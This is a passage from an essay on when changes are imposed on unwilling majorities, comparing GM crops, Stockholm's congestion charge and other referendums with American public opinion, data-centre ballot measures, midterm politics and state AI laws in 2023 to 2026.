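European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops also benefited from a rule that required permission for new crops. In an official European Union (EU) survey from 2010, about six in ten people disagreed that their governments should encourage GM food. Resistance had begun more than a decade earlier. Campaigners destroyed test fields and pressured shops, and from 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had broken trade rules by delaying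 approvals. The ruling did not lead to widespread planting. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and seventeen countries did so for their whole territory.

Markets helped opponents of GM food. From 1996, British supermarkets sold a labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was popular at first. When customers turned against GM food, the supermarkets withdrew the purée and removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, because they would otherwise have lost customers to competitors. People could easily avoid GM food as long as it was labelled.

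Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food in Europe won only a partial victory, because farmers there feed their animals on tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya, most of it GM, and shops do not have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs. People who tell pollsters that they oppose GM food therefore eat products that depend on it, mostly without knowing, so their purchases are not evidence of consent. Public opposition also doesn't show that GM food is harmful, and most scientific reviews have not found that it is.

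In both cases opponents could win by refusing a licence. The French and Greek governments, by contrast, needed continued funding from investors or other governments, and no vote at home could compel those funders to provide it. A few cases can't establish that this explains the difference, but the explanation fits the earlier argument that a ban works best when its causes and effects stay within the country.

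### Stockholm's change of mind

Stockholm charges motorists for driving into or out of the inner city on weekdays. Each crossing initially cost the equivalent of €1 to €2, depending on the time of day (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012, *The Stockholm congestion charges*). Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce a congestion charge. His party then needed the small Green Party's support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a trial of the charge.

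Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, tracked residents' opinions with six surveys. The figures below leave out people who answered "don't know".

| Survey | State of the scheme | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Politicians had announced a trial | 43% |
| 2005 | The trial was about to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | The trial had run for about four months | 53% |
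| December 2007 | The permanent charge had run for four months | 65% |
| 2011 | The permanent charge had run for four years | 68% |

The trial ran from January to July 2006. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30 to 50%. The city then switched the charge off and held a referendum in September, in which 53% voted to bring it back. The surrounding towns had no say, though some held their own votes. Eliasson finds that a majority opposed the charge when these votes are added to the city's. But only towns where polls already showed a majority against the charge held votes, so the combined total is not a fair measure of regional opinion either.

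Eliasson found little evidence that support grew because people saw the charge work. Residents' views of its effect on congestion became somewhat more favorable in 2006 but had returned to roughly their old level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. It also rose from 15% to 53% among the drivers who paid most often.

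Many residents did not notice how their own behavior and opinions had changed. Surveys suggest that people were unaware of about three-quarters of the reduction in their own car trips. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they both supported the charge and had grown more positive about it that year. When researchers asked in 2007 about the same period, only 13% said they had become more positive.

Eliasson suggests several other explanations. People may dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so someone who would not pay €2 for a faster journey may, once used to clear roads, be unwilling to accept a slower one to save €2. The debate also calmed down. Before the trial, both sides had treated the charge as a moral question about cars, freedom and the environment. Later the national and regional governments agreed to spend the revenue from the charge on a new road around the city, and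 by then every major party had accepted the charge.

### Whether later approval is consent

There is a good argument that Stockholm's residents consented. They had lived both with and without the charge, so they knew what they were choosing. The charge was off on the day of the vote, so people who preferred to leave things as they were had a reason to vote no. They could have voted no without much hardship, and politicians had promised to respect the result. Hume's examples suggest conditions for real consent, and this vote met them much better than most elections do. The 34% in 2005, by contrast, measured support for something few residents had experienced.

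There is also a good argument that they did not. A majority opposed the trial, the mayor had promised not to hold one, and it went ahead anyway. If later approval could excuse this, any government that expected people to get used to a policy could ignore their opposition. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians in this way, and worries that planners will treat the fact that preferences change as permission to shape them. His findings make this worry more serious, because if people came to support the charge without learning anything new about it, and forgot that they had ever opposed it, they might have come to support a worse policy in the same way.

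Each argument is right about a different period. Stockholm's voters agreed in September 2006 to have the congestion charge from then on, but they had not agreed to the seven months of charging before the vote. People may come to like a change imposed on them and then have no reason to want it reversed, but they should still have been asked first. The later rise in support from 53% to 68% is weaker evidence of consent than it seems, since by then no party was offering to abolish the charge.

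The vote mattered because the city could easily have gone on without the charge. A change that has taken thirty years is seldom so easy to undo.

Stockholm looks less typical when compared with other cities. Edinburgh held its referendum before introducing a charge, and a clear majority voted against it, as Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* notes. Hårsman and Quigley (2010), in *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing*, called Stockholm the only case in which citizens had decided on road charges after trying them. Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, became another in 2014. It had introduced a charge in January 2013, and twenty months later 57% voted against it. The vote was only advisory, and the city council kept the charge, which was paying for a large share of a package of new transport projects. Ordinary local politicians had thus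 imposed a change, on a small scale, that most voters opposed.

### What famous cases leave out

Writers on democracy mention Greece far more often than Gothenburg. A dispute becomes famous when a majority loses dramatically or wins against the odds. Hardly anyone remembers the plans that governments quietly dropped because voters would have hated them, or the changes that people disliked but never organised against.

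The cases here show that a majority may lose, as in Greece, or win, as in Austria, but they can't show how often each happens, because historians may write about defeats more often than victories. If majorities won 180 of 200 disputes, and historians wrote about 10 of the 20 defeats but only 5 of the victories, a reader would think that majorities lose two-thirds of the time, when they lose a tenth. The error could also run the other way, if most defeats leave no record because people gave up before anyone counted how many objected. To measure how often majorities lose, researchers would have to start from a complete list, such as every national referendum in a given period, and find out what happened after each one.

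Requiring a recorded majority also favours short disputes over government decisions. In every case below except Britain's, the change resulted from choices that politicians made within a few months or years. Slow changes that come through markets seldom reach voters as a government decision, so history offers the fewest polls and votes on the type of change this report examines.

| Case | What people said, and how anyone measured it | What they tried | What happened | What they said afterwards |
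|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, enclosure and industry | Unknown. Few could vote and nobody polled | Riots, rebellion, petitions for the vote | The change continued, and protective laws followed | Some autobiographers were positive, but few were women |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | 76% for a renewed union, on a confusing question | Little organised resistance to dissolution | The union dissolved in December | Ukrainians had voted over 90% for independence. Most Russians later regretted the collapse |
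| Russia, economic reform | 53% approved in April 1993 | Votes for parties opposed to reform | Reform continued, with privatisation that nobody voted on | The main pro-reform party won about 15% in December 1993 |
| France, 1983 | 51.8% elected a president with 110 proposals | No mass campaign to restore the programme | The government chose austerity | Voters chose a more pro-market parliament in 1986 and re-elected the president in 1988 |
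| Greece, 2015 | 61% rejected the lenders' terms, while about three-quarters wanted the euro | An election and a referendum | The government accepted similar terms | Voters re-elected it, and a party formed to oppose the deal won 2.9% |
| Austria, 1978 | 50.5% voted against a nuclear plant | Protests and a referendum | The plant never opened | The ban became broadly popular after 1986 |
| GM crops in Europe | About six in ten opposed encouraging GM food in a 2010 survey | Boycotts, protests, national bans | Little planting, but large imports of animal feed | Seventeen countries banned cultivation in 2015 |
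| Stockholm, 2006 | 34% supported a charge just before the trial | Demands for a referendum | The trial went ahead, and 53% voted to bring the charge back | 68% supported it in 2011 |
| Gothenburg, 2014 | 57% voted against an existing charge | An advisory referendum | The council kept the charge | The vote itself came after twenty months of experience |

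## AI development and public opinion, 2023 to 2026

Few polls exist on slow changes that spread through markets, but pollsters began asking about AI within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers can therefore compare what people said with what companies and governments did next.

Many Americans were already wary of AI in 2023. That August, 52% of American adults told Pew that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 38% in 2022. In July the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, published a YouGov poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up.

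### Too fast

In each of four American polls from 2026, a majority said AI was advancing too fast. The Fox News figures below come from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AP-NORC figures come from the Los Angeles Times. The other figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026). A dash means the source gives no figure.

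| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The polls can't show whether this majority grew, shrank or stayed the same between February and September. In Pew's survey, 16% said they weren't sure, while the AP-NORC figures leave almost nobody undecided. Excluding the unsure respondents raises Pew's 63% to 75%.

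The polls also differ on who is worried. In a second YouGov poll, in late May, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about half in the AP-NORC poll. Adults under 45 were slightly less worried than older people in the YouGov poll, but AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

### Slower, but not stopped

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults in mid-September, in which people generally wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both if China slowed down too, but otherwise a president who wanted to follow public opinion could not tell from these answers whether to slow development.

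A pollster can make people choose, but the result depends on how attractive each option sounds. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording probably raised support for the careful approach, since hardly anyone is against being careful.

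The polling company Public First offered a starker choice in September, in a survey for the news outlet Politico of more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site, between 45.1% and 50.8% in each country agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause, while between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted companies to continue. More people favoured a pause than opposed one in every country, but with a margin of error of 2.2 points, no country had a clear majority for it. The question also combined the claim that AI was advanced enough with the proposal to pause, so a doctor who fears the next generation of models but wants better AI for diagnosis might have rejected the combined statement.

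In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which was about harm instead of speed, 57% of respondents called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for themselves. ABC News reported that critics felt more strongly than supporters on both questions. For example, 17% thought AI was extremely bad for society, and only 2% thought it was extremely good.

*How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar gap in a Fox News poll from a year earlier, in which 50% called AI good in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society. The two answers are equally genuine. A household in the village with the wood stoves could truthfully say that its own stove was useful and that stoves were bad for the village.

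### Countries that welcome AI

All of these polls come from North America and western Europe. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

Ipsos questioned people online, and in poorer countries its samples are more urban and better educated than the population. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The question was about AI products, so a person could welcome them and still want development to slow down. But the 80% figure would have to be more than 30 percentage points too high for the true share to be a minority.

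China and Indonesia together have more than twice as many people as the six countries in the Public First survey. If the relevant public is everyone AI affects, nobody has shown that a majority opposes it. A national majority still has a claim to decide what happens in its own country. But American voters can't stop a Chinese company from training a model, and a ban on American models would also affect people abroad who want to use them.

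### What happened meanwhile

More Americans used AI even as they told pollsters that it was moving too fast. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

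Companies also kept building data centres. By November 2026, they had more than 200 planned or under construction in Ohio alone, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A research foundation linked to the state's Chamber of Commerce estimated data centre investment there at $40 billion through 2030.

President Donald Trump refused to slow AI development, arguing that doing so would give China an advantage. He called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in September he announced that technology leaders had signed an agreement to police themselves. Before the midterm elections he also defended data centres, saying that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

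When people got a chance to vote on AI data centers, opponents usually won. The majority's complaints seem to have been ignored in the events described so far, but pollsters had mostly asked about AI in general, which town councils can't vote on.

### Voting on data centres

In April 2026 voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future data centres by about two to one. Katzenberger (2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. The city already had a large project that Trump supported. In June voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Governing reports that the developer of a proposed site there had withdrawn in March, so opponents had defeated that project before the vote.

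Many more places voted on 3 November. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites a count by the election website Ballotpedia in which opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other counts run as high as 47 because organisations disagree about which measures to include.

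Ohio had 21 of these local questions. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reports that eleven were on outright bans, which passed with an average of about 73% of the vote. Under milder measures, Grove City now requires a citywide vote before anyone builds a very large development, and the village of Perry makes developers post a bond to guarantee the jobs and tax revenue they promise. Voters also removed officials who had supported data centres, including three city commissioners in Piqua and the mayor of Urbana.

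Most of these measures reached the ballot because opponents had organised, so the results exaggerate how often opponents would win in other American towns. But in a broader NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters were opposed too.

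In the October poll, about two-thirds of people opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country. Opposition was stronger when the question was about their own communities, so some of those opposed to a local data centre may accept one elsewhere.

The votes will affect construction less than their margins suggest, because projects already permitted or under construction will mostly go ahead. A company that one town refuses can also try another. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*) and still had more than 200 projects on the way.

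A town's ban doesn't protect its residents from higher electricity prices either, because demand from data centres elsewhere in Ohio raises bills across the state. Conserve Ohio, a campaign group, wants to solve this problem with a state constitutional amendment banning large data centres. To propose an amendment, campaigners must collect signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Record turnout in November raised the number they need, and *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) describes this as a new obstacle for the group.

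Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development, but public opposition changed his position quite quickly, and in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system that granted them. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called his pause one "in name only", promised a moratorium of her own, and beat him in November.

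### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. How much AI appears to have helped them depends on the question pollsters asked. In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue. Gallup found that voters ranked them tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

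These results can all be true because a voter may regard prices, corruption, health care and data centres as major factors but can name only one as the most important. Most voters seem to have cared about AI, but very few would have changed parties over it alone.

A Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers found that opponents of local data centres were more likely to support Democrats for Congress, even after accounting for party and ideology. But respondents answered both questions in the same August survey, so some may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked were campaigning against them.

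The AI industry had spent heavily to avoid this outcome. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Of the 48 congressional candidates it supported, 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

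Leading the Future's most prominent victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary. The group had spent $8 million to help defeat him, while a rival group had spent $15 million supporting him. The side with less money won, so spending alone can't explain the result. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

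The AI industry may have responded to the polls before politicians did. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI campaign networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept's reporter thought the networks had held back once they saw how unpopular AI was.

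Public First, the group that supported Bores, is not connected to the polling company. It wants stricter regulation and spent more than $63 million. Some of its money comes from the AI company Anthropic. The two best-funded campaigns on AI policy therefore both depended on people who make or invest in AI, and neither wanted to stop its development. Voters who wanted to stop it had few candidates to choose from. One was William Lawrence of Michigan, who won a House seat after calling for a pause, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

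### State laws and attempts to override them

With little action from Congress, state legislatures have written most American AI law. They considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a technology trade group's count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the same group had asked him to veto.

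Technology companies and the Trump administration have sought federal rules to replace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's could conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these steps was a law passed by Congress.

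Colorado's experience suggests that the federal government can weaken a state law without formally overriding it. The state passed a wide-ranging AI act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important requirements for safety and testing. The lawsuits were probably part of the reason for the change, but Colorado's elected legislators passed the replacement and may have had other reasons.

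The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would originally have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including safety audits. Since the midterms, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the bill and leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

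The bill could still be blocked in the Senate or vetoed. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators. Some proposals can get 60 votes. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. That bill would change who pays for AI's electricity but would not affect how fast companies develop AI.

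In 2024, the European Union (EU) adopted a general law on AI that bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it is poor evidence that the EU was responding to the polls described here. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has more recently supported a cautious approach to the most powerful models and announced talks with leading AI companies, though the talks do not commit anyone to a slower pace.

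### Has anyone imposed AI on Americans?

The six tests for imposed change give different answers for AI in general and for data centres.

Opposition should persist when the question is worded differently, and some of it does. All four American polls on the pace of AI found that a majority thought it was too fast. The majority that calls AI bad for society depends more on the wording. When YouGov (2026) let people answer in March that the effects on society would be equally positive and negative, 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects, compared with 16% who expected mostly or entirely positive ones. Opposition is also lower when the question is about a pause or about people's own lives.

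It is less clear whether people would stay opposed if they were better informed. In the same YouGov poll, 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects, well above the figure for all adults. It is more likely that people who already liked AI started using it first than that using it won them over, because attitudes got worse as use spread. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, the share who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, while more people came to believe that it did more harm than good. A deliberative poll on whether to slow development would be better evidence. Stanford researchers ran a deliberative poll for Meta in 2023, but it was about how chatbots should behave.

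Very few Americans want to stop AI completely, so AI in general fails the test of whether people would remove the change for everyone. Americans might still vote to slow it down, but "slower" has no agreed meaning, and the polls don't show what people would give up for it.

Opposition to data centres passes this test much more easily. Local bans were binding, and voters had reason to think the bans would cost money. Earlier CBS polling had found that more people expected data centres to be good for local tax revenue than bad for it. Large majorities voted for the bans anyway. But they gave up only a building and its taxes, and could go on using AI from data centres elsewhere.

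There is little good evidence about what happens to people who refuse AI while others adopt it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45% between April and November 2025. Some of those who started may have found it useful, and others may have feared for their jobs. These figures don't measure how many would have lost anything by refusing. The study of parents who would pay for AI but want schools to ban it suggests that the fear of falling behind is real, though only a minority of those parents mentioned it.

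Electricity is a clearer example. Data centres can raise bills even for people who never use AI. In one poll described by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI's growth, while 21% named job losses.

Many of Americans' political attempts to stop data centres and regulate AI have succeeded, and a change is imposed only if the majority's attempts to stop it fail. Attempts to slow AI development itself have hardly begun. Congress has not voted on a pause, and no state has held a referendum on one. One president's refusal does not yet mean that every means open to the public has failed, because voters had their first national election on the subject only in November.

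When attempts do fail, it may be because voters wanted something else more. Trump says they want to stay ahead of China, but the AP-NORC poll only partly supports this. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

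Voters ranked the cost of living far above AI, so they may have kept supporting politicians whose AI policies they disliked. But lower living costs and stricter AI rules don't obviously conflict. In Ohio, opponents of data centres argued that limiting them would keep electricity bills down. A poll could give a better idea of people's priorities by asking them to choose between packages, such as faster growth with light AI rules or slower growth with strict ones.

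The last test, whether people later came to approve and why, can't be applied yet. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that AI use was rising while opinions of AI were getting worse. If approval rises over the next decade, researchers will have to ask whether AI improved, people got used to it, or AI persuaded them.

### Override, acceptance or delay

A serious case can be made that AI's developers are already overriding the public. A majority has said for several years that AI is moving too fast, but development has continued. The federal government tried to defeat state AI laws in court, and data centre projects with permits went ahead even after towns voted against them. The two richest campaigns in the AI debate had industry money, so hardly anyone with money and influence proposed what many voters had told pollsters they wanted. If the public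 objects only to a few visible buildings while its dependence on AI grows, it could lose control of the larger change despite winning every local vote.

The weakness in this case is that it treats a wish for slower progress as a settled demand that politicians have refused. Most Americans want some AI, and few had made its pace a condition of their vote. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek event that the voters he heard from felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than anger about one specific thing AI was doing. Their grievance is real, but it would be hard to write a law that addresses it.

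Others see the same evidence as acceptance. About seven in ten adults have tried AI, half say it is good for them personally, and almost none call it the most important issue. On this view, people complain about AI as they do about cars, but their behaviour shows what they really want. This is a reasonable account of someone who pays for a chatbot at home, but it doesn't explain why voters who presumably use AI too would remove a mayor over a data centre. An employee who uses a required tool also hasn't necessarily agreed to it.

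Ordinary political delay explains more of the evidence. The public became worried within a year of ChatGPT's release, but people took longer to connect AI with something they could vote on. Once they did, candidates changed their positions within months. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him. Divided government will slow any federal law on AI, but it slows most legislation, including laws the AI industry wants. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even the head of a technology trade group agreed that AI needed more oversight and argued mainly about who should provide it.

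So far, AI is an unpopular change that Americans have partly accepted and partly resisted, and they still have other ways to resist it. The case that AI is being imposed on them would be stronger if Congress or the courts struck down state rules that had lasting majority support. It would also be stronger if companies avoided local bans by building elsewhere, and the opponents who won those votes got higher electricity bills anyway. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia, although this may have nothing to do with Ohio. Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which could push them back towards towns that don't want data centres.

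Delay can also override what voters want, even if no one intends it to. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal to suspend some state AI laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If a state passes a moratorium in 2029, data centres finished in 2027 will still be running, and firms that dismissed their clerks will have to decide whether to hire and train new ones. By then, voters who would have chosen a slower start may no longer have a practical way to get one.
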